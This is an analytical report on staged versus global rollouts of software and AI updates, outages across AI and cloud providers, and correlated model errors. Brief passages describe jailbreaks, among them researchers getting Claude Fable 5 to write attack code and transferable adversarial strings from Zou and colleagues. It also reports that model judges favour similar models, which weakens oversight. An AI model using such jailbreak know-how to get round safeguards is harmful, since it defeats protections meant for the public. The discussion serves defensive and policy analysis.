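A rollback needs an earlier version to return to. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to older models and the value of those models for research. Storing weights is cheap, but it doesn't keep a model running. Anthropic noted that the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, so an old model may need chips and compatible serving software before it can replace a faulty new one.

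## When a fast global update is the safer choice

Staging every AI update is the safer policy only if each delay does less harm than it prevents. Delaying a new feature usually meets this condition, because users lose little by waiting another day, but delaying an update that protects people from an attack already under way may not.

Releasing a security patch in stages can help attackers, who study patches to find the flaws being fixed. An attacker with one computer in the first group to receive the patch can find the flaw while computers in later groups are still unpatched.

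### The security industry's case for speed

The maker of a flawed program may take weeks to write a patch, and customers may take weeks to install it. In the meantime, a detection pattern like those CrowdStrike sends can protect machines, and it is most valuable in the first hours of an attack.

Attackers have also become much faster. Google's security researchers track the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figure as 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch came out, so users are already targets while they wait for it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes such early attacks as routine.

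The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, which are a small minority. Rapid7, a security company, confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, about twice the 71 in 2024. Researchers disclose thousands of serious flaws every year, so for most patches, spending a day in a canary stage probably does no harm.

AI may change that. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn published patches into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. The model had each source code change but not the original bug report or internet access. It built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released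 the version that fixed the first exploited flaw 18 days after publishing the source code change.

Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview still used eight of 21 flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to attract exploits, but the model crashed Windows with 13 of those. So a vendor can't rely on such ratings to decide which patches can safely wait.

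Windows Autopatch, a service that updates companies' computers in stages, typically takes seven days to reach 90% of them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that rollouts lasting several weeks no longer make sense.

That conclusion seems right, although the tests covered only part of an attack. A criminal also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used only the browser's code engine, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine.

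The results are weaker evidence against short stages. The median Firefox patch waited 19 days between the public fix and the release, and a one-hour canary stage would lengthen that wait by about 0.2%. Mozilla can protect users far more by releasing fixes sooner than by skipping the canary, and it has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

### Weighing the delay against the damage

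A simple model makes the tradeoff explicit. Let:

- q be the chance that the update is faulty
- d be the chance that the canary catches the fault
- F be the loss per machine if the fault reaches it
- a be the average hourly loss per machine that lacks the update
- T be the delay in hours

Staging saves money only if the update is faulty and the canary catches the fault, so the expected saving per machine is q × d × F. The delay costs a × T per machine. Staging pays when:

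q·d·F > a·T

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, the canary catches 95% of faults, a fault costs $600 per machine and the canary stage lasts an hour. The $600 is close to the average for the CrowdStrike outage, which comes to $635 if Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses is divided by Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines, though the two estimates cover different sets of machines. The expected saving from staging is 0.001 × 0.95 × $600, or $0.57 per machine. Staging is therefore worthwhile if leaving a machine unprotected for that hour costs less than $0.57 on average.

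If a break-in costs $10,000, the average loss per unprotected machine reaches $0.57 an hour when attackers break into about one in every 17,500 of them each hour. In a fleet of 8.5 million, that means about 485 break-ins an hour. A fast-spreading worm could reach that rate, but few other attacks would come close.

Longer stages are harder to justify because the canary catches most faults early. Suppose it catches 80% of them within ten minutes, 95% within an hour and 99% within a day. In the table, each extension of the wait is a separate decision.

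| Extension of the wait | Extra faults caught | Expected saving per machine | Worth it if an unprotected machine loses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to 10 minutes | 80% | $0.48 | $2.88 an hour |
| From 10 minutes to 1 hour | 15% | $0.09 | $0.11 an hour |
| From 1 hour to 1 day | 4% | $0.024 | $0.001 an hour |

On these figures, a vendor facing a loss of $1 an hour per machine should wait ten minutes but not an hour. Even when an update is urgent, a vendor usually has time for a very short first stage.

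A security vendor might reply that its content is far safer than this, with perhaps one faulty update in 100,000. At that rate, the one-hour stage would be worthwhile only if the loss was below about half a cent an hour. But a good record is weak evidence of so low a fault rate. The vendor would need about 300,000 updates without a fault to be 95% confident of it, and the next update might use a field that none of the earlier ones did, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

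### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the size of the canary, but this doesn't matter much. Machines in the canary neither benefit from the staging nor get the update later because of it, so accounting for them would shrink both sides of the inequality by the same proportion.

False alarms matter more. If 2% of harmless updates trigger an alarm and each alarm takes ten hours to investigate, the average delay grows by 12 minutes. That more than doubles the wait for an urgent fix with a planned stage of ten minutes.

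The formula also treats a as constant, but the danger rises once attackers have read the patch. If a vendor sends a patch to its first ring on Monday and its last on Friday, most of the harm may come on Thursday. But attackers cannot download a repair that a company makes only on its own servers, so staging that repair reveals much less.

The probability q that an update is faulty also varies between updates. Engineers who write a fix overnight test it less than they would a planned change, so the most urgent updates are often the most likely to be faulty. For those updates, both the expected harm from delay and the expected harm from a fast global release are higher.

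Adding up losses machine by machine probably understates the damage of a worldwide failure. If one office fails, a company can borrow technicians from its other offices, but not if they all fail at once. Attacks can also spread from machine to machine, so each unprotected computer can endanger others. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

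Cloudflare's second outage of late 2025 may look like a consequence of protecting websites quickly. Earlier that week, a critical flaw had become public in React Server Components, a tool that many websites use, and Cloudflare was adjusting its proxies to block attacks on it. Cloudflare (2025) describes both outages as starting with a deployment that was meant to reduce a security problem and that reached the whole network.

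The account of events in the same report is more complicated. Engineers made two changes:

1. They increased how much of each request the proxy holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect as many React users as possible. This change went out in stages.
2. During that rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They switched the tool off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

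The second change caused the outage. The engineers made it with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. They had used the killswitch before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The older of Cloudflare's two proxies correctly skipped that set, but a defect that had been in the code for years made it try to read the set's results anyway, and it returned an error when there were none.

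Websites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed rules failed for about 25 minutes. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alarms led engineers to declare an incident within three minutes, so a rollout with a five-minute first stage would very probably have caught the fault.

The second change was not urgent. The testing tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so leaving it on for another hour would have exposed no one. In the formula, a was zero, so even a tiny chance of a fault would have justified a short staged release. Cloudflare had a real reason to hurry the first change, but released that one gradually.

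The outage is therefore poor evidence that protecting customers requires risky global pushes. It suggests that emergency work makes people rush the minor changes that go with it. A killswitch has to act everywhere at once when it is stopping real damage, but engineers can test it beforehand on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

### Emergency fixes to AI systems

AI providers also have to respond to urgent threats. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, can spread online within hours. The provider can tighten a filter or edit the system prompt in minutes, but new weights take much longer to train and test, and they may change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The sensible order is usually to contain the problem with a filter or prompt change and then release new weights in stages. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when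 it edited GPT-4o's prompt before rolling the model back.

Filters are generally safer than prompts for this purpose. A faulty filter blocks too much or too little, whereas a new line in a system prompt can have side effects on any answer, as Anthropic's limit on message length did in Claude Code.

Anthropic had to replace a filter quickly in June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone on 12 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July with a new safety filter, called a classifier, which stopped the reported technique in over 99%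 of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The jailbreak probably did not justify 19 days without the model. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, leaving the old filter in place for a few more days would have added little danger. Anthropic has an interest in that judgement, although government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

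Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. In effect, these ratings estimate a, the harm done by each hour of delay. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

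A staged rollout works badly for a filter against deliberate misuse. A security patch that has reached 90% of machines protects those machines from the flaw, but an attacker can get around a filter that covers 90% of accounts by using one of the others. Someone with ten accounts picked at random has a 65% chance that at least one still lacks the filter. The protection is weak until the rollout is nearly complete, and the misuse mainly harms outsiders who may never have used the service.

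A gradual rollout can do more harm than good for some updates, so AI providers should not stage every update.

A provider can test even an emergency filter before enforcing it by running it silently, recording what it would block without blocking anything. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and a new filter would wrongly block one in 200, or 500,000 a day. In a silent run on 10,000 requests, about nine seconds of traffic, the filter would wrongly flag around 50. Because genuine attacks are rare, engineers would know almost immediately that the filter was too strict.

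Relaxing a filter is much less urgent. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly" (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of the blocked requests were harmless. In August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Researchers with legitimate questions had lost two months of help. That loss mattered, but spending another week releasing the looser filter in stages would have added only slightly to it.

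### Giving a model to chosen users first

AI companies sometimes give a few organisations access to a powerful model before releasing it to the public. This resembles a staged rollout but has a different purpose. The first users in a staged rollout, called the canary group, should resemble the whole population, whereas a provider giving selective access picks users who differ from the public, because it trusts them or because they can use the model to prepare for its wider release.

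OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the danger of disinformation and spam. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full one. OpenAI called this a staged release, but each stage made a larger model public rather than giving the same model to more users. GPT-2 did not cause the harm OpenAI had feared. The delay may have helped people prepare, or the fears may have been exaggerated, and one case is not enough to tell which.

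*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares that episode with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and describes both as partly promotional. Publicity may well have played a part, but the evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and the later tests on Firefox and Windows showed how quickly it could turn a patch into an attack.

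Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

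A head start helps only if the repairs reach users in time. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The public received Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, about two months after the partners received Mythos Preview. Medical devices and industrial machines often take longer than that to patch. Selective access also favours large companies, since a small hospital outside the project benefits only when its suppliers fix their products.

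Giving expert organisations early access to a model does not replace a canary release. Security engineers using a model to test software are unlikely to discover that it flatters lonely users or gives worse answers in Thai. A provider that moves straight from 200 expert organisations to the general public will have learned a lot about the model's capabilities but little about how it behaves with other users.

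Selective access may also become permanent, whereas a staged rollout is meant to end with everyone having the same version. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had described one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

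Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's title. That delay applies to the initial training of Anthropic's next model, and its main aims are to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

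Anthropic paused those releases because it already knew of a weakness, so a canary would have added little. A model that helps one criminal in a million users can do serious damage yet look harmless in a small trial. Waiting for better filters is reasonable in that case, even though legitimate users go without the model. But one company's pause delays misuse only until a competitor releases a similar model, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

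## Dependence on a few providers

The last premise of the argument for staging AI updates is that users cannot protect themselves, because they depend on a few providers. That dependence takes three forms:

- Many users rely on one provider, so a single fault reaches all of them.
- Several providers rely on one supplier, such as a data centre or a network company, so they can go down together.
- Different models make the same mistakes, so asking a second model may only confirm the first one's error.

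Each form of dependence can cause correlated failures, which occur together because they share a cause. A business with accounts at two AI companies can keep working when one of them has an outage. The second account helps little if both companies rent the same data centre, or if both models misread a contract in the same way.

### Market shares and hidden overlaps

Three companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, put Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%.

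Content delivery, which means carrying and protecting websites' traffic, is more concentrated. In late 2025, the survey company W3Techs found that a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare, and that these made up about four-fifths of the sites using any such service it could identify. W3Techs counts a hobby site the same as a bank's, so its figures are a poor measure of how much important traffic Cloudflare carries.

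The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its ranking should be treated with some caution, but it has less reason to exaggerate the combined share of 88%, which matters more here. Among the public, ChatGPT is far ahead of some rivals, with roughly a billion monthly users compared with about 117 million for Grok, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai.

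Market shares understate the dependence because AI companies also rent from one another. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, built its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, for Grok. By measuredai's count, Anthropic now leases roughly 325,000 AI chips there and Google has contracted for about 110,000. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month. A customer who pays for Claude as a backup to Grok may therefore be relying on Grok's owner for both.

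### What a shared cause does to a backup

Suppose a company uses two AI services, each down 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005).

If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a data centre both use, that cause alone takes both down 0.05% of the time. Their separate failures overlap for another 0.0045 × 0.0045, or 0.002%, for a total of about 0.052%. The company is then without any service for about twenty times as long as it would be if the failures were independent.

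| Arrangement | Share of time with no service | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 0.5% | 44 hours |
| Two services, independent | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| Two services, a tenth of downtime shared | 0.052% | 4.6 hours |
| Three services, the same tenth shared by all | 0.050% | 4.4 hours |

The second service is still worth having, since it removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime. Adding a third with the same weakness would cut downtime by only about eleven minutes a year. The company would do better to replace one of its two services with one that has different suppliers.

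The 0.5% figure is realistic. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was down for 8 hours and Claude for 13, or about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time.

### AI services that failed with their suppliers

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, which began with an oversized configuration file, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude. The models were presumably still running, but many users couldn't reach them because their traffic went through Cloudflare's proxies. Some visitors to ChatGPT saw a message asking them to unblock the web address of Cloudflare's bot check, which wrongly suggested that the problem was in their browser. A shorter Cloudflare outage on 5 December affected Claude again, as well as the AI search service Perplexity.

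Perplexity had also gone down in October 2025, when the internet address for AWS's database service in Northern Virginia became unavailable. ChatGPT was disrupted too, according to Tauschek in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, a note from the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group.

A provider may itself depend on another provider. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, a Cloudflare storage product also failed, because Cloudflare kept part of it on another company's equipment. Tauschek reports that this impaired several Cloudflare services, including one for running AI models, for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Customers who had bought from both companies to spread their risk lost some services from each.

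In November 2026, a months-old fix at Microsoft failed under load, causing an outage that disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot 365. Haranas doesn't say whether the trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic affected ChatGPT and Claude or only staff email. It seems more likely that only email was affected, because the fault was in the servers behind Microsoft's office programs.

### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

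On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Outages of a single service were common by then, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail together.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex begin to fail for some users |
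| About 14:45 to 15:15 | Users and outside monitors report failures of Google's Gemini |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's incident ends |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI reports Grok fixed |

The companies disclosed little about the outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and later recorded another period of errors, while Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name them. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Google never acknowledged a Gemini failure.

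ChatGPT's main failure was the shortest of the three but drew the most complaints. American users filed over 35,000 reports about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok (Tiwari, 2026, *Global AI Blackout*). Most of that gap presumably reflects how many people use each service.

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime on the day of the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although people first suspected a shared cloud or network supplier. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

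The Memphis data centre is a better candidate for two of the three. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in the city. Claude's errors also began within seven minutes of Grok's.

An explanation for the Memphis outage came out the following week. Construction work had accidentally hit a power line, and the failure affected Anthropic and Google as tenants, according to *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese article by 杨 that draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The extent of the outage remains puzzling, because Anthropic's contract covers all of Colossus 1 and Grok therefore presumably ran on other machines. SpaceXAI has not said which of its buildings lost power.

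A power failure in Memphis probably explains most of what happened to Claude and Grok. If so, no software update was involved and a staged rollout would not have helped, though spare power equipment might have. SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment usual at large cloud companies, because xAI had built them at record speed and planned to add the rest later. 杨 reports that new managers are installing more backup power and cooling and want fuller tests before a site opens, even if this slows expansion.

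When one AI service fails, its users may move to another and overload it. ITPro reports that some users on X thought this happened to ChatGPT after Claude and Grok went down. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Something similar seems to have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and Perplexity blamed its own failure on a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

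This theory is less convincing for 2026. If all of Grok's monthly users had turned to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's audience would have grown by about 12%. Claude's business customers could have added more traffic, because their software may automatically switch to another provider and repeat failed requests. But OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error and did not mention unusual traffic. The theory fits Gemini's brief trouble better, because that began just after ChatGPT failed.

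Unrelated outages at two providers can overlap by chance, and Notebookcheck's figures allow a rough estimate of how often. If ChatGPT is down for 8 hours in 90 days and Claude for 13, and the outages are unrelated, both should be down at once for about three minutes in that period. At that rate, the overlap would take about three years to add up to 34 minutes, the time OpenAI took to apply its fix. But outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is high and engineers are making changes. If they all fell within the same quarter of the week, the overlap would reach 34 minutes in about nine months.

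OpenAI's routing error could therefore plausibly have coincided with a power failure elsewhere by chance. Nobody has shown a cause common to all three companies, and the evidence fits two separate accidents better than a single one.

### The monoculture argument

Computer scientists borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Geer, Bace and colleagues applied it to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that because most computers ran Windows, an attacker who found one flaw could strike most of the world's machines at once. The machines were connected, so a worm could spread faster than people could respond. Customers could not easily switch to other software, because Microsoft's programs worked best with one another. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical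 industry.

A trade association whose members competed with Microsoft published the paper, but that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. A better objection is that an organisation running three operating systems has to repair flaws in all three, while an intruder may need a flaw in only one. Using a variety of software protects an industry more reliably than it protects a single company. An airline that had put CrowdStrike's product on some computers and a rival's on others would still have lost some of its check-in desks in July 2024.

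Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared tool can do harm even if it never breaks down. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each can rank them with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, so each firm does better by choosing it. Yet under some conditions the two firms together hire worse people than if both had relied on their staff.

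As a simplified example, suppose two firms can each screen applicants with the same algorithm or with their own staff. The algorithm overlooks the best applicant 20% of the time, and each firm's staff do so 25% of the time, independently. If both firms use the algorithm, nobody hires the best applicant in 20% of cases. If both use their staff, that happens in only about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). The shared algorithm becomes the better choice for the pair once it overlooks the best applicant less than 6% of the time. Monoculture is therefore a drawback that a sufficiently accurate tool can outweigh.

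### Different models, same mistakes

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if different people wrote them. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

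Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on much of the same public text, and some learn partly from other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

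Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will often agree anyway. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

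Part of this agreement may come from the tests. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions in a widely used benchmark contain an error, such as a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. As models improve, faulty questions make up more of their remaining "errors", so the trend towards shared mistakes could look stronger than it is. But faulty questions cannot easily explain the hiring results or the judges' favouritism.

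Shared mistakes matter most when a company uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a person reviews every disagreement. If the models err independently, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in the leaderboard result. They then give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. The check still catches most errors, but it misses about nine times as many as it would if the models erred independently.

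Models can also give similar answers that aren't wrong. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. This does almost no harm to a single user, but millions of people who write with such models may drift towards the same phrases.

The likeness has limits. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to develop strings of text that get past a model's safeguards, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 and in about 2% on Claude 2. Those models are old, and safeguards have changed a good deal since, but the gap shows that companies can build systems that don't share a weakness.

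### The reply: large providers are more reliable

Defenders of large providers can argue that the alternatives fail more often. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run their own server that is down 1% of the time, and then all move to one cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time. Each clinic loses about 9 hours a year instead of 88. But all the clinics now lose the same 9 hours, so none can send urgent patients to a neighbour whose computers still work. The move does more harm than good only if an hour of downtime is more than ten times as bad when every clinic is down as when one is. That could be true for emergency care but is unlikely for appointment reminders.

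A large provider also has other sites that customers can move to if one is damaged, which a small local company might not have. Drone strikes in March 2026 damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that after further drone activity in the region weeks later, customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites.

This reply is weaker for AI than for the cloud. Large cloud companies commonly promise at most 0.1% downtime, while ChatGPT and Claude have recently been down four to six times that. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), the number of days when a major AI app drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, across four apps. Some of the increase may be because people rely on AI more and complain sooner. Companies that run their own models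 rarely publish their downtime, so nobody knows whether they do better.

Using two systems instead of one costs more and adds faults. A company with two providers has to pay for two contracts, test both systems and maintain the software that switches between them, which can also break. Running two versions of the same software side by side contributed to the Azure Front Door failure of October 2025. Having two proxies limited Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 to sites on the older one, but there would have been no outage if Cloudflare had already retired it.

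### What customers can do

| Precaution | Provider's outage | Shared supplier's outage | Faulty model update | Mistake common to most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Helps | Helps only if its suppliers differ | Helps | Rarely helps |
| Pinned version | No help | No help | Helps until the provider withdraws it | No help |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Helps | Usually helps | Helps | Rarely helps |
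| Staff or ordinary software | Helps | Usually helps | Helps | Helps |

On 3 September, some businesses that had followed the usual advice to have a second provider found that it helped less than they had hoped. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching does little when several services fail at once. The backup provider also needs spare capacity. If three equally sized providers each run at 75% of capacity and one fails, moving its customers to the other two would push them to 112.5%.

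A prompt that works well with one model may give badly formatted answers with another. Tauschek advises testing the backup model in advance on real prompts, tools and safety rules, and keeping the contract and reserved capacity active. A company could go further and send the backup 5% of its ordinary work every day, which would reveal most problems before an emergency. It should also avoid moving the main and backup models to new versions in the same week.

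Switching is riskiest for AI agents, because a failed request may leave a task half done. If an agent has already paid an invoice when its model becomes unavailable, a second agent that restarts the task may pay it again. Tauschek recommends saving an agent's progress outside the provider's systems and designing actions so that repeating them has no further effect.

Pinned versions don't help in an outage, but they spread risk across an industry because customers who upgrade in different months don't all encounter a new fault on the same day. That benefit disappears when the provider sets a single date for withdrawing the old version.

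**An open-weight model**, whose weights anyone can download, can run on the customer's own machines without an internet connection. Notebookcheck describes models small enough for a phone and one that needs a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They are weaker than the large hosted models, but Notebookcheck considers an independent model more useful in an outage than a second subscription. A small model may be good enough to sort support tickets, but for a long programming task it may be better to wait three hours for the hosted model. The customer also has to install security fixes itself, and a model used only in emergencies may not work when it is needed.

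**Staff and ordinary software** are the only fallback in the table that also helps with mistakes that most models share. A bank can let customers speak to a person, and a hospital can go back to its old search tool. But staff may become less skilled at working without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Regular practice without the AI would still be a sensible precaution, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

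Users can therefore protect themselves to some extent. A business with engineers and money can greatly reduce its exposure to outages and bad updates. Someone using a free chatbot can open a different one when the first stops responding, but has little defence against a behavioural fault, because there is no sign that they should switch.

### What financial regulators have found

Financial regulators have studied this dependence more closely than most, because banks that fail together can damage the whole economy. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms reported that outside companies supplied a third of their AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Of the firms surveyed,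 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few models, a flaw could lead all of them to misjudge the same risk. Traders using similar models might also sell the same assets at once, which would deepen a fall in prices. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, had listed both supplier concentration and correlated trading among the main risks of AI in November 2024. Both bodies based their warnings on how firms buy and use AI, rather than on a past crisis caused by a shared model.

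The Board returned to the subject in October 2025 and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked comparable data and had trouble judging which AI services a bank could not do without.

Customers, too, cannot judge how concentrated their risk is or whether a failure will recur when several providers fail together and nobody explains why, Charlie Dai of the research company Forrester told ITPro. Even during an outage, the supplier responsible can be hard to identify. After Cloudflare withdrew customers' address prefixes in February 2026, some of those affected might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the problem, according to a ThousandEyes report that Haranas cites.

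Disclosing shared suppliers would help, but names alone would not be enough. Anthropic's lease in Memphis was public from May 2026, but customers also needed to know how much of Claude's service ran there and whether Anthropic could move it elsewhere if the site lost power. A detailed public map would be hard to keep current because AI companies constantly move work between data centres, and it could help an attacker choose a target. Companies could instead give the details to large customers and regulators in confidence, and name the supplier publicly after a serious outage.

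## Liability and rules for faulty updates

Disclosure alone would not make a provider release updates more carefully. A customer could demand staged releases in its contract, a court could make a vendor pay for skipping them, or a regulator could order them. So far the clearest requirement has come from another company, Microsoft, through its partnership programme for security vendors.

### What contracts left customers to bear

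When the July 2024 update failed, CrowdStrike's standard terms limited its liability to "fees paid". Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Business Insider that customers who had signed those terms could expect no more than a refund. A company that had paid $50,000 for Falcon and lost $2 million in sales would get back at most $50,000.

In its terms, CrowdStrike also promises little about updates, which it supplies "on an as available basis". It forbids customers to stress-test its products or publish performance data, although they may compare products for their own use. Buyers therefore learn little from one another about a product's reliability.

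Many cloud contracts offer service credits, which are discounts on later bills, when a service is down for too long. In a 2021 agreement for Humio, a product for searching computer logs, CrowdStrike made these credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for missing its uptime target. The agreement defined downtime as a failure to access the service. Under that definition, a customer would get no credit if an AI service kept responding but gave bad answers.

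AI companies limit their liability too. For users outside Europe, OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms capped it at $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater.

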